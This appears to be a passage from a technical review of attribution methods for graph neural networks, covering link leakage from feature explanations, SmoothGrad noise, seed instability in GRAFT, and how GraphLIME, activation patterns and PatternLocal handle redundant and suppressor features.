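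Xie and Lu tested NAM by deleting a growing share of each paper's neighbours. On Cora, accuracy fell faster when they followed NAM's ranking than when they deleted neighbours at random. They didn't compare NAM with the gradient summed over each node's features, so the test doesn't show whether the extra rules help.

### What feature scores reveal about links

Privacy researchers have measured how much the scores for a node's own features reveal about its links. They worry that an organisation might publish these scores as explanations while keeping the links secret, such as those in a social network.

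In *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, Olatunji, Rathee and colleagues (2022) compared how similar the scores are within linked and unlinked pairs of nodes. The measure was again the AUC, here the chance that a linked pair has more similar scores than an unlinked pair. On Cora, the AUC was 0.984 for raw gradients and 0.799 for the node features themselves, which are the papers' word lists. On a trading network with only eight features per node, it was 0.681 for raw gradients and 0.535 for the features.

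Two later studies added random noise, the usual way to protect private data. In Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra (2025), in *ReconXF*, the noise affected the nodes' features and labels but not the published scores. In Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, it affected the scores themselves. Both studies used trained models to guess the links, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a simple similarity measure. The table shows the AUC on Cora for raw gradients and for GraphLIME, which selects features statistically related to the predictions in a node's neighbourhood:

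| Information used to guess the links | Raw gradient | GraphLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores (2022) | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Exact scores and noisy labels (2025) | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Noisy scores (2026) | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The 2026 paper concludes that GraphLIME and GNNExplainer reveal more than gradients on every homophilic graph, but its results only partly support this. With a graph convolutional network on CiteSeer, another citation network, the AUC was 0.90 for GNNExplainer and 0.80 for the raw gradient, but only 0.67 for GraphLIME. The features also contained much of the information about links. When the same kind of attack used noisy word lists instead of noisy scores, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Cora.

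An explanation can reveal links without being a good explanation. Olatunji and colleagues measured fidelity by keeping the highlighted features, replacing the rest with random values and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. On Cora, it did in 23% of cases for raw gradients and 89% for Zorro, a method that searches directly for features that preserve the prediction. The low figure for gradients may partly reflect the formula used, which multiplies each feature by its score. This suits scores between 0 and 1 better than gradients, which can be any size.

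### Whether a node's gradient depends on its neighbours

The two papers by Sahoo and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the gradient. The 2025 paper describes it as including the full graph context. The 2026 paper calls it "a purely local quantity" that depends only on the first layer's weights and the node's own features, not on message passing, and uses this to explain why gradients should reveal little about links.

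The gradient formula contradicts the second description. In a two-round network, even the slopes for a node's own features include the second layer's weights and entries of $S$, which depend on the links. These slopes also depend on which hidden units are active at the node and its neighbours, and therefore on other nodes' features.

In the three-node example with the ReLU, node a's slopes for its own two features were 7/12 and 1/12. If its neighbour b gains feature 2, the second hidden unit switches on at a, and the slopes become 5/6 and −5/12. The slope for a's own feature 2 changes sign although a's own features have not changed. If the link between a and b is deleted instead, both slopes become 1.

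"Full graph context" is also too broad, because only nodes within two links can affect these slopes through their features. The 2026 study used three rounds, which extends the range to three links. It also took the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, so the neighbours also affect the gradient through those probabilities.

The study's measurements could not have answered the question, because even a score computed only from a node's own features would reveal some links if linked nodes have similar features.

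In a linear network, the gradients of all papers with the same predicted subject would point in the same direction, so their similarity would mainly indicate whether two papers share a subject. About 81% of Cora's links join papers on the same subject, compared with about 18% of random pairs. Knowing only whether two papers share a subject would therefore give an AUC of about 0.82, well below the 0.984 that Olatunji and colleagues measured. Overlapping neighbourhoods probably explain part of the difference, because they tend to give linked papers similar active hidden units and therefore similar gradients.

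## Noise and instability in attribution maps

People call an attribution map noisy for three reasons. Its scores may change sharply between nearly identical inputs, retraining the network may change them, or thousands of small scores may hide the few large ones. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Jumps between nearly identical inputs

In a network with ReLUs, the slopes of a class score stay constant until a hidden unit switches on or off, and then they jump. The score itself doesn't jump. As an example, let $x$ be the average of one measurement over a node and its four neighbours, and let the output be

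$$f(x) = x + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.50) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.51) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.52).$$

| $x$ | Output | Slope for $x$ | Slope for each node's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.505 | 0.525 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.515 | 0.535 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 0.525 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.2 |

Between the second and third rows, one node's measurement rises by only 0.05. The output rises by 0.01, but the slope changes from 1.0 to −0.6 at all five nodes because they all feed the same hidden units.

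*SmoothGrad* (2017) attributes much of the speckle in the maps of image networks to such rapid changes in slope. It also notes that the speckle may be real, because scattered pixels might matter to the network's output. In the example, the negative slope is correct because the output falls between 0.51 and 0.52, but it doesn't hold for any larger change.

This matters more when the features are counts or 0/1 indicators. The smallest real change to a Cora paper adds or removes one word, which moves an average over five papers by 0.2. That is twenty times the width of the interval where the slope is −3, so there may be no other real input within the range that the raw gradient describes.

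### What SmoothGrad averages away

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. For a table of node features,

$$\mathrm{SG}_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\big(X+E^{(k)}\big),$$

where $E^{(k)}$ is a table of independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual advice is to set $\sigma$ to 10–20% of the features' range and to use about 50 samples.

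If the noise in $x$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average slope in the example is 1.006 at $x = 0.505$ and 0.994 at $x = 0.515$, compared with raw slopes of 5 and −3. These averages assume an unlimited number of samples. With 50 samples, the average has a random error of about 0.22, so two runs on the same network give slightly different maps.

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2024) describes the average as a convolution of the gradient with the noise distribution. With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. Averaging removes bumps much narrower than the noise but keeps broader ones, so the choice of $\sigma$ determines which bumps are treated as noise.

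A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so SmoothGrad returns its weights unchanged. Smoothing therefore can't correct the weight given to a suppressor or an arbitrary split of weight between redundant features.

Results on citation networks are mixed. Llorente and colleagues found no difference between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient when they deleted neighbours. Rathee and colleagues used the same fidelity test as Olatunji and colleagues, keeping the highlighted features and randomising the rest. On Cora, with a graph convolutional network, the prediction stayed the same in 44% of cases for SmoothGrad and 15% for the raw gradient. Randomising every feature also left it unchanged in 15% of cases. Here too, the gap between the methods may partly reflect the size of the scores rather than their order.

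### Independent noise and dependent features

Some of SmoothGrad's noisy inputs have impossible values. Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 photographs with noise of 20% of the pixel range, and 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside that range. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the same share of pixel values will be out of range.

With 0/1 features, noise makes half of the values for absent words negative and pushes half of the values for present words above 1. The other half are fractions, which 0/1 features cannot take either. The noise can also be larger than the feature row it is added to. The row of a paper with 20 words has length $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, while noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ in all 1,433 entries has a typical length of $0.2\sqrt{1433} \approx 7.6$.

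Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which sets the noise for each feature according to how far the feature's value is from the nearer end of its range. This keeps nearly all the samples within the range. But for a feature at exactly 0 or 1, the distance is zero, so AdaptGrad adds no noise and returns the raw gradient.

Even if each value stayed in range, the inputs would be unrealistic, because SmoothGrad draws the noise for each feature separately. If "monte" and "carlo" always occur together, the noisy copies contain different amounts of each. Such inputs never appear in the training data, so the network's gradients there depend partly on how training happened to divide the weight between the two words.

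The same applies to linked nodes. If a measurement has standard deviation $s$ at each of five linked nodes and a correlation of 0.8 between any two of them, the average of the five has a standard deviation of $0.92s$. With independent noise of the same size, the average has a standard deviation of only $0.45s$, because much of the noise cancels. Under strong homophily, SmoothGrad therefore samples mostly rare inputs, where the values at linked nodes differ, and too few inputs where those values rise and fall together.

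### Maps that change after retraining

Benchmarks use "stability" for two properties. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran each method repeatedly on the same trained network. The raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all scored a perfect 1.00 because none of them involves chance. GNNExplainer, which starts its search from random values, scored 0.96 to 0.97 for features. A score of 1.00 in this test doesn't mean that a second network trained on the same data would give the same map.

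A network's initial weights and the order of its training data are usually random. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists both as known reasons why the attribution maps of image networks vary. Researchers fix these random choices with a number called a seed, and they train the same network design with several seeds to compare the resulting maps.

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph. Each node had four features: its number of links, the average number of links of its neighbours, and two measures of how densely its surroundings are connected. Every network reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's importance scores for the features changed with the random seed, sometimes drastically. The networks may have learned to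 rely on different features, or GNNExplainer's search may have ended at different answers. The experiment can't separate these causes. A gradient method would remove the second cause because it doesn't involve a search.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, used the raw gradient on networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, and compared four separately trained copies of each of six designs. Two copies agreed on the most important node in 50–52% of decisions, and on the most important group of features, such as time windows or distances, in 63–99%. Agreement on groups is higher partly because there are only four groups to choose from, compared with 50 customers. Afifi's explanation is that many nodes have nearly equal scores, so a slight difference between two networks is enough to reorder them.

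### GRAFT's lists of important features

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) reports the largest test of retraining with node features. Its method describes a whole class instead of a single prediction. For each class, it picks ten varied nodes, starting with the node closest to the average of the class's hidden representations, then repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. It computes Integrated Gradients for each node with a zero baseline and 50 steps, averages the absolute scores over the ten nodes, and lists the 20 features with the highest averages.

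Taking the absolute value of each score hides whether the feature raised or lowered the output. It also breaks completeness, which the paper claims to preserve, because absolute scores can add up to more than the change in output. As written, the formula scales only the chosen node's own features, so words in neighbouring papers get no score.

Sahoo and Mishra used 13 datasets, including citation networks, co-authorship networks, Amazon products and Wikipedia pages. They trained four designs on each dataset, with five seeds per design, for a total of 260 networks. The designs were graph convolutional networks (GCN), graph attention networks (GAT), GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, and GIN, which adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them.

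#### A planted feature

One test of whether GRAFT finds a feature that a network relies on used an artificial feature, set to 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and for 5% of all other nodes. After a new network was trained on this data, the feature ranked in the top three of GRAFT's list for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and design, and first in nine of them. On Cora, it stayed in the top 20 even when the percentages were changed to 60% and 40%.

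This is an easy test, because few real words separate classes so well. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting which features are common in the class would also find the planted one. The gradient adds evidence that the network uses that feature.

The planted feature also appeared in the lists of other classes, for example in four of the other six on Cora. With a zero baseline, it can get a nonzero score for one of these classes only if at least one of the ten chosen nodes has it. Ten random nodes would include a node with the feature about 40% of the time, and GRAFT's preference for unusual nodes probably makes this more likely. The feature would then count as evidence against the class, but the score doesn't show this because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

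#### Overlap between seeds

Sahoo and Mishra compared the lists from different seeds by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share $m$ features have an overlap of $m/(40-m)$, so sharing half their features gives 0.33. The average overlap was below 0.33 in 41 of the 52 combinations of dataset and design.

The table shows some of the combinations, with the network's accuracy when it receives only the listed features, the accuracy it loses without them, and the accuracy of assigning every node to the same class. All accuracies are averages over the classes.

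| Dataset and design | Overlap | Shared features (approx.) | Accuracy with only the list | Accuracy lost without it | Same class for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.902 | 19 | 0.793 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.292 | 9 | 0.674 | 0.228 | 0.167 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.202 | 7 | 0.903 | 0.168 | 0.067 |
| Coauthor-Physics, GCN | 0.128 | 4–5 | 0.785 | 0.062 | 0.200 |
| Squirrel, GCN | 0.038 | 1–2 | 0.204 | 0.007 | 0.200 |
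| Photo, GIN | 0.951 | 19–20 | 0.134 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Squirrel, GIN | 1.000 | 20 | 0.200 | −0.003 | 0.200 |

Even the low overlaps are far above chance. Coauthor-Physics has 8,415 features, so two random lists of 20 would share 0.05 features on average, compared with the four or five observed. But retraining the network would still change about three-quarters of the list. The high overlap for a GCN on Cora is an exception even for that dataset, where the other designs have overlaps of 0.21 to 0.33. A later comparison in the paper reports it as 1.000 for what appears to be the same setting.

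Sahoo and Mishra count the perfect overlap on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, among the method's successes. But the GIN did no better than guessing one of the five classes when it had only the listed features, and removing them made no real difference. The list is perfectly stable but doesn't explain the predictions, possibly because these networks barely used the features. If nearly all the scores were zero, sorting them could return the same 20 features every time. The GIN on Photo also combines a high overlap with an accuracy close to guessing.

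#### Other comparisons

Sahoo and Mishra also replaced Integrated Gradients with gradient times input, using one seed on three datasets. Each cell shows the accuracy with only the listed features, first for Integrated Gradients and then for gradient times input:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.775 / 0.756 | 0.634 / 0.548 | 0.884 / 0.773 | 0.718 / 0.405 |
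| CiteSeer | 0.627 / 0.533 | 0.794 / 0.364 | 0.793 / 0.468 | 0.401 / 0.237 |
| Wisconsin | 0.272 / 0.272 | 0.200 / 0.200 | 0.578 / 0.436 | 0.200 / 0.200 |

Integrated Gradients did better in nine cases and tied in three. Two of the ties were at 0.200, again no better than guessing among five classes. The two methods can differ here even for a GCN, because these networks have biases and GRAFT's formula scales only one node. Nerini and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods for single predictions, so the advantage of Integrated Gradients may be specific to GRAFT's class lists.

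Selecting features by word frequency was competitive with GRAFT. On Cora, a GCN had an accuracy of 0.773 with the 20 most frequent features of each class, 0.793 with GRAFT's features, and 0.153 with random features. Sahoo and Mishra also trained a simple classifier on each type of feature list, without using the graph's links. GRAFT's features gave higher accuracy than the most frequent features on five of ten datasets and lower accuracy on the other five.

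Different designs often relied on different features. On Texas, a small network of university web pages, at least three of the four designs agreed on 53% of the top 20 features. The figure was 29% on Cora and 4% on Squirrel.

### Why the lists change

Redundant features could explain some of this instability. The Coauthor-Physics results are consistent with this explanation, since networks with different seeds produced mostly different lists of features that still kept much of the accuracy. Removing a list lowered accuracy by only 0.062, so the thousands of remaining features must have carried much of the same information.

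The study doesn't isolate this cause, because each seed changed both the initial weights and the split between training and test data. Two networks may therefore have learned from different examples, which may favour different words even if no two words are redundant.

GRAFT's choice of ten nodes also contributes to the instability. Retraining changes the hidden representations, so the method may pick different nodes. To show the benefit of GRAFT's selection rule, Sahoo and Mishra drew ten random nodes per class five times, using a single trained GCN. The resulting lists had an overlap of 0.192 on Cora and 0.116 on CiteSeer. Those lists used gradient times input, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the table, but on both datasets changing the nodes altered the list more than retraining did. Always picking the same nodes makes the list reproducible but not more representative of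 the class.

A cleaner experiment would keep the data split and the chosen nodes fixed and vary only the initial weights. Adding up the scores within each group of strongly correlated words would then test whether redundancy causes the instability. If it does, the group totals should stay nearly the same from seed to seed while the individual scores change.

### Reading 1,433 scores per node

Even a stable map can be hard to read. A Cora map has 1,433 scores per node, so a paper and its four neighbours have 7,165 scores, not counting the neighbours' neighbours. If ten words in a node's row score 1 each and the other 1,423 score 0.02 each, the small scores add up to about 28, nearly three times the total of the ten large ones, and a heatmap of the row would look mostly like background.

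Rathee and colleagues measure this spread by entropy. They divide the scores by their total to get values $p$ that sum to 1, then compute $-\sum p\log p$, which equals $\log k$ when $k$ nodes share the score equally. For a GCN on PubMed, another citation network, the average entropy of the node scores was 2.91 for the raw gradient and 2.89 for SmoothGrad. With natural logarithms, both correspond to about 18 equally important nodes, so smoothing hardly concentrated the map.

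In image recognition, one can also smooth the finished map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found that this helped some methods point to the right part of a picture. Smoothing works because adjacent pixels usually belong to the same object, whereas adjacent words in Cora's vocabulary have no such connection.

Nerini and colleagues measured how long a list of features a reader would need. They replaced features in the order each method ranked them, using values from a typical node of another class, until the prediction changed. For node classification, this took about 25 replacements with gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, and 50 with the raw gradient. One replacement could change a feature at all the neighbours at once, so the number of altered cells was larger than the number of replacements. They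 stopped counting at 100 because they think a person can't meaningfully inspect a longer list.

Large numbers of near-zero scores also distort comparisons between maps. For this reason, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph models of the weather, uses Pearson's correlation of the scores instead of Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose two maps give positive scores to the same 20 words of a Cora paper, in unrelated orders, and zero to the 1,413 absent words. Their rank correlation is above 0.999 because both maps rank the absent words below the present ones. Pearson's correlation would still be about 0.75 if the positive scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Comparing only the words that are present avoids the problem.

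A short list of features helps only if the reader knows what they are. Many datasets identify features only by number, and a reader can't judge from "word 42" whether a network relies on something sensible. GRAFT's last step gives a language model the top 15 features and the class name, and asks for a short description. Volunteers rated the accuracy of these descriptions from 1 to 5. The average was 4.48 for Cora and 4.38 for CiteSeer, where the features had names, but 4.59 and 4.79 for two Amazon product datasets whose features were treated as anonymous in the rating study. The raters could hardly have checked those descriptions against the features, and a language model can write a plausible description from the class name alone. Sahoo and Mishra did not test whether raters could distinguish these descriptions from ones based on shuffled features.

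## Attribution methods that account for dependence

A gradient depends only on the trained network and the input, so it can't show which features tend to occur together. The methods in this section also use data from nearby nodes or the whole training set. GraphLIME keeps one feature from a redundant group and tends to drop the others. Activation patterns and PatternLocal score a feature by its covariance with the output. Conditional Shapley values fill in unknown features with values that fit the known ones.

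### GraphLIME step by step

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) is designed to produce a short list of features for each prediction. It is named after LIME, which explains any model by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs for altered copies of the input. GraphLIME instead compares nodes that already exist in the graph.

The method first collects the node in question and all nodes within a few links of it (two in the experiments). For each of these $n$ nodes, it records the features and the network's predicted probability of one class.

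It then builds a kernel matrix for every feature. This is an $n \times n$ table of how similar each pair of nodes is in that feature alone:

$$K^{(k)}_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}{2\sigma_x^2}\right).$$

The entry $K^{(k)}_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have the same value of feature $k$, and it falls towards 0 as the difference between the values grows. The matrix $L$ compares the nodes' outputs in the same way. GraphLIME centres each matrix so that every row and column averages zero, then rescales it so that its squared entries add up to 1. The resulting matrices are $\bar K^{(k)}$ and $\bar L$.

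The last step looks for a combination of feature matrices that reproduces the output matrix:

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \ \frac12\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \rho\sum_k \beta_k .$$

If nodes that differ in "neuron" also differ in their outputs, the matrix for "neuron" resembles $\bar L$ and its coefficient $\beta_k$ is large. The penalty $\rho$ pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The features with the largest coefficients form the explanation.

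This optimisation problem is the HSIC Lasso, which Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012) proposed in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* for choosing among thousands of features. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence by how well two centred kernel matrices match. With the kernel used here and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two quantities are independent, so it also detects non-linear dependence. *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) added the rescaling of the matrices, because a larger unscaled HSIC doesn't necessarily mean a stronger association. The rescaled measure runs from 0 to 1.

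### Redundancy minus relevance

Multiplying out the square shows how the HSIC Lasso treats redundant features. Let $R_k$ be the relevance of feature $k$, meaning its rescaled HSIC with the output, and let $D_{km}$ be the rescaled HSIC between features $k$ and $m$. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\underbrace{\frac12\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m D_{km}}_{\text{redundancy}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_k\beta_k R_k}_{\text{relevance}}\;+\;\underbrace{\rho\sum_k\beta_k}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}.$$

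Take two features with relevances 0.8 and 0.7, a mutual dependence of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.05. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\beta_1^2+\tfrac12\beta_2^2+0.9\,\beta_1\beta_2-0.75\,\beta_1-0.65\,\beta_2 .$$

With the first feature alone, the minimum is at $\beta_1 = 0.75$. Increasing $\beta_2$ from zero would then change the objective at a rate of $0.9\times0.75-0.65 = 0.025$, which is positive, so $\beta_2$ stays at zero and the solution is (0.75, 0). The second feature gets no score, although it is nearly as relevant as the first. If the two features were independent, the solution would be (0.75, 0.65). The second feature drops out once the mutual dependence exceeds about 0.87.

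For 0/1 features such as Cora's words, the mutual dependence equals the squared correlation, whatever the kernel width. A dependence of 0.9 therefore means a correlation of about 0.95, so one word rarely displaces another unless the two nearly always occur together.

For exact duplicates, such as "monte" and "carlo", $D_{12}=1$ and the relevances are equal. If both are 0.8, the objective is

$$\tfrac12(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2-0.75\,(\beta_1+\beta_2),$$

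which depends only on the sum of the coefficients. Any split that adds up to 0.75 is equally good, including (0.75, 0), (0, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.25). Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, count it as an advantage over GNNExplainer that the HSIC Lasso is convex, so that an algorithm can reach the lowest possible value of the objective. But with duplicates, many solutions share that value, and the one that comes out depends on the algorithm. With gradients, the arbitrary split came from training the network. Here it comes from computing the explanation.

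### What GraphLIME can miss

GraphLIME selects the few features that best account for differences in the network's output across a neighbourhood. It doesn't test what happens when a feature changes. Duval and Malliaros point out in *GraphSVX* (2021) that it only stores the network's original predictions.

A feature can matter to the network without varying in the neighbourhood. If every paper within two links contains "neuron", the centred matrix for that word is all zeros and the word cannot enter the list, even though deleting it from all of these papers might change the prediction. Homophily makes it more likely that all the papers in a neighbourhood share a word.

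GraphLIME can also list the wrong member of a redundant pair. Suppose a network gives all the weight to "carlo" and none to "monte", but GraphLIME keeps "monte". The list is still a good guide to the outputs in the data, but it misrepresents the network's weights. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) measure faithfulness by setting the unlisted features to zero and comparing the outputs. In this example, that would remove "carlo", the only one of the two words that the network uses. They also prove an upper limit on GraphLIME's unfaithfulness, proportional to the length of the vector of the node's unlisted features. The limit treats two unlisted words the same way even if the network uses only one of them.

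A network can use features that are individually independent of its output. In the earlier example where the target is the product of two coin flips, a perfect network's output is independent of each flip, so both relevances are zero with enough data. A suppressor's relevance is also zero if the network cancels the noise as well as possible.

The estimates are also unreliable in small neighbourhoods. If a paper has four neighbours and each of them has three others, GraphLIME has 17 examples from which to choose among 1,433 words. A word that varies among the 17 papers but is unrelated to the output has, by chance, an average relevance of at least 1/16, or about 0.06, which is more than the penalty in the example above.

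GraphLIME's coefficients can't be negative, so its list doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the output. The method also pairs each node's features with that node's own output. If "perceptron" occurs in a neighbour and raises the score of the paper being explained, GraphLIME compares the word with the neighbour's prediction instead of with that score. It uses the links only to choose the neighbourhood, although Huang and colleagues mention that one could also multiply the kernel matrices, entry by entry, by the link matrix.

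The computation needs no access to the network's weights, but it needs $n^2$ numbers for each feature. In total, this is about 414,000 for the 17 papers and 1.4 billion for a neighbourhood of 1,000.

### GraphLIME's experiments

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on Cora and PubMed with GraphSAGE and graph attention networks. In the first experiment, they added ten random noise features to each node and explained 200 test predictions. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely listed a noise feature, while LIME usually listed between one and four. This test is as easy as one that shuffles a feature.

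Randomly chosen lists contained about as many noise features as LIME's. This is surprising because 25 features drawn at random from Cora's 1,443 would include at least one noise feature only about one time in six. Either the lists were much longer or the random procedure did not give all features an equal chance of being chosen.

The second experiment simulated users deciding which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues marked a random 30% of the features as untrustworthy, and a prediction deserved trust if removing those features left it unchanged. The table gives the F1 score for lists of ten features, which combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of predictions deserving trust that users trusted.

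| Method | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, attention | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy removal | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random list | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

The simulated users followed different rules for different methods. With GraphLIME and LIME, they distrusted a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy features on the list changed the output of an approximate linear model. With the other three methods, they distrusted it if the list contained even one untrustworthy feature. The second rule is much stricter, since a list of ten randomly chosen features has only about a 3% chance of containing none of the untrustworthy 30%. GraphLIME's lead over LIME is informative because both were tested under the same rule, but its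 lead over GNNExplainer may come from the difference in rules.

The harsh rule also doesn't fit the results for random lists. If users trusted only 3% of predictions, F1 could hardly exceed 5, yet the table shows values of 22 to 40. The actual procedure probably differed from the published description.

In the third experiment, the simulated users had to pick the better of two networks whose test accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. They picked the one whose explanations contained fewer noise features. They chose correctly more often with GraphLIME than with LIME or GNNExplainer, both of which were only slightly better than guessing.

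None of the experiments included a gradient method. Huang and colleagues had ruled gradients out because gradient maps can be misleading, gradients can saturate, and the problem is worse for discrete inputs such as the link matrix. None of these objections concerns correlated features. Integrated Gradients was designed to deal with saturation. The link matrix is separate from the node features, and in PubMed those features aren't discrete, because they measure how characteristic each word is of a paper.

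Agarwal and colleagues later included both kinds of method in tests on nine datasets. Gradient methods did poorly on faithfulness and on stability under small changes to the input. But random explanations were at least as faithful as the established methods, so a low faithfulness score in this test is weak evidence against gradient methods in particular.

### Activation patterns

Stefan Haufe and others proposed activation patterns in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The weights of such a model show how to compute the output from the features. An activation pattern describes the reverse relation, namely how each feature varies with the output. For a linear model with weights $w$, the score of feature $j$ is

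$$a_j=\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)=\sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_m)\,w_m .$$

In the two-feature suppressor model, the second weight is $w_2=-w_1\,c\,s_1/s_2$. The suppressor's score is therefore

$$a_2 = w_1\,c\,s_1s_2 + w_2\,s_2^2 = w_1\,c\,s_1s_2 - w_1\,c\,s_1s_2 = 0 .$$

The first term is the suppressor's covariance with the other feature's contribution to the output, and the second is the suppressor's covariance with its own contribution. Training sets the model's weights to cancel the shared noise, so the two terms also cancel.

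For the informative feature, Wilming and colleagues give $a_1=w_1s_1^2(1-c^2)$. This uses only the covariance of the noise. The definition calls for the covariance of the features, and $x_1$ also contains the target $z$, which has variance 1. The score is then

$$a_1 = w_1\big(1+s_1^2(1-c^2)\big).$$

With the values used earlier ($s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$), the correction raises $a_1$ from 0.20 to 0.91. The suppressor still gets zero, because $z$ is not part of $x_2$ and is independent of the noise.

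Activation patterns also remove the arbitrary split of credit between duplicate features. If a share $p$ of all papers contain both "monte" and "carlo" and the rest contain neither, each word has a covariance of $2p(1-p)$ with the output, whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (5, −3). The three models make the same predictions on the data, so they get the same scores. However, "carlo" gets full credit in the (2, 0) model, which doesn't use it.

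The calculation also applies to linked nodes. For the air-quality sensors, the best model takes the reading from the sensor next to the factory and subtracts 0.8 times the average reading of its four distant neighbours. Each neighbour's reading has a covariance of $1-0.8\times1.25=0$ with this output, so the neighbours score zero. This requires a model that can remove the weather noise. A graph convolutional layer that can only average all five sensors leaves that noise in its output, and every sensor's reading then has a covariance of 1.2 with the output. The four distant sensors therefore score as high as the one next to the factory, even though they are unrelated to the pollution.

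Activation patterns show which features rise and fall with the model's output over the whole dataset. They need little computation, only one covariance per feature. But they give one map for all predictions, so they can't explain why the model's prediction for one paper differs from its prediction for another.

They can also miss features that the model uses. Suppressors score zero by design. In the coin-flip example, both features score zero because covariance is computed for one feature at a time. A feature with a strong but symmetrical effect, such as temperature in the heating and air conditioning example, can score zero too. Unlike covariance, HSIC would detect that effect.

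### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced PatternLocal, which adapts activation patterns to non-linear models and single predictions. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near the input, with weights $w$ from LIME, a gradient or a similar method. It then takes real examples from the training data, gives more weight to those close to the input, and computes the approximation's output $\tilde y=w\cdot x$ for each. The score of feature $j$ is

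$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where "near" means that close examples count for more and $\lambda$ stabilises the result when there are few of them. Using $\tilde y$ instead of the true labels keeps the scores tied to the model.

The paper illustrates this with three features, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$. The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor that contains only the noise $d$. The best model computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1-s_2)$, up to a common factor. At $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-0.5$, the gradient is proportional to (−0.5, 1, 1.5), so the suppressor ranks first. According to the paper, PatternLocal gives scores proportional to (−0.5, 1, 0).

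The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method gives more weight to nearby examples, and this weighting changes the covariances. Suppose that the features are normally distributed, that $d$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ all have variance 1, and that the weights follow a bell curve of width $h$ around the input. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ then becomes $(\Sigma^{-1}+I/h^2)^{-1}$. The table shows the resulting scores without the stabilising term, scaled so that $x_2$ always has 1:

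| Width $h$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Close to zero | −0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

The width of PatternLocal's neighbourhood determines how far the method corrects for dependence. In a very narrow neighbourhood, all features vary equally and independently, so PatternLocal reproduces the gradient. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but makes the covariances global.

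In the paper's experiments, the researchers knew which pixels were important, and they tuned each method's settings, including PatternLocal's width, so that its attributions would match those pixels on separate validation images. On real data, the important pixels would not be known, so there would be nothing to tune against. Tuning took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores for each combination of task and noise level.

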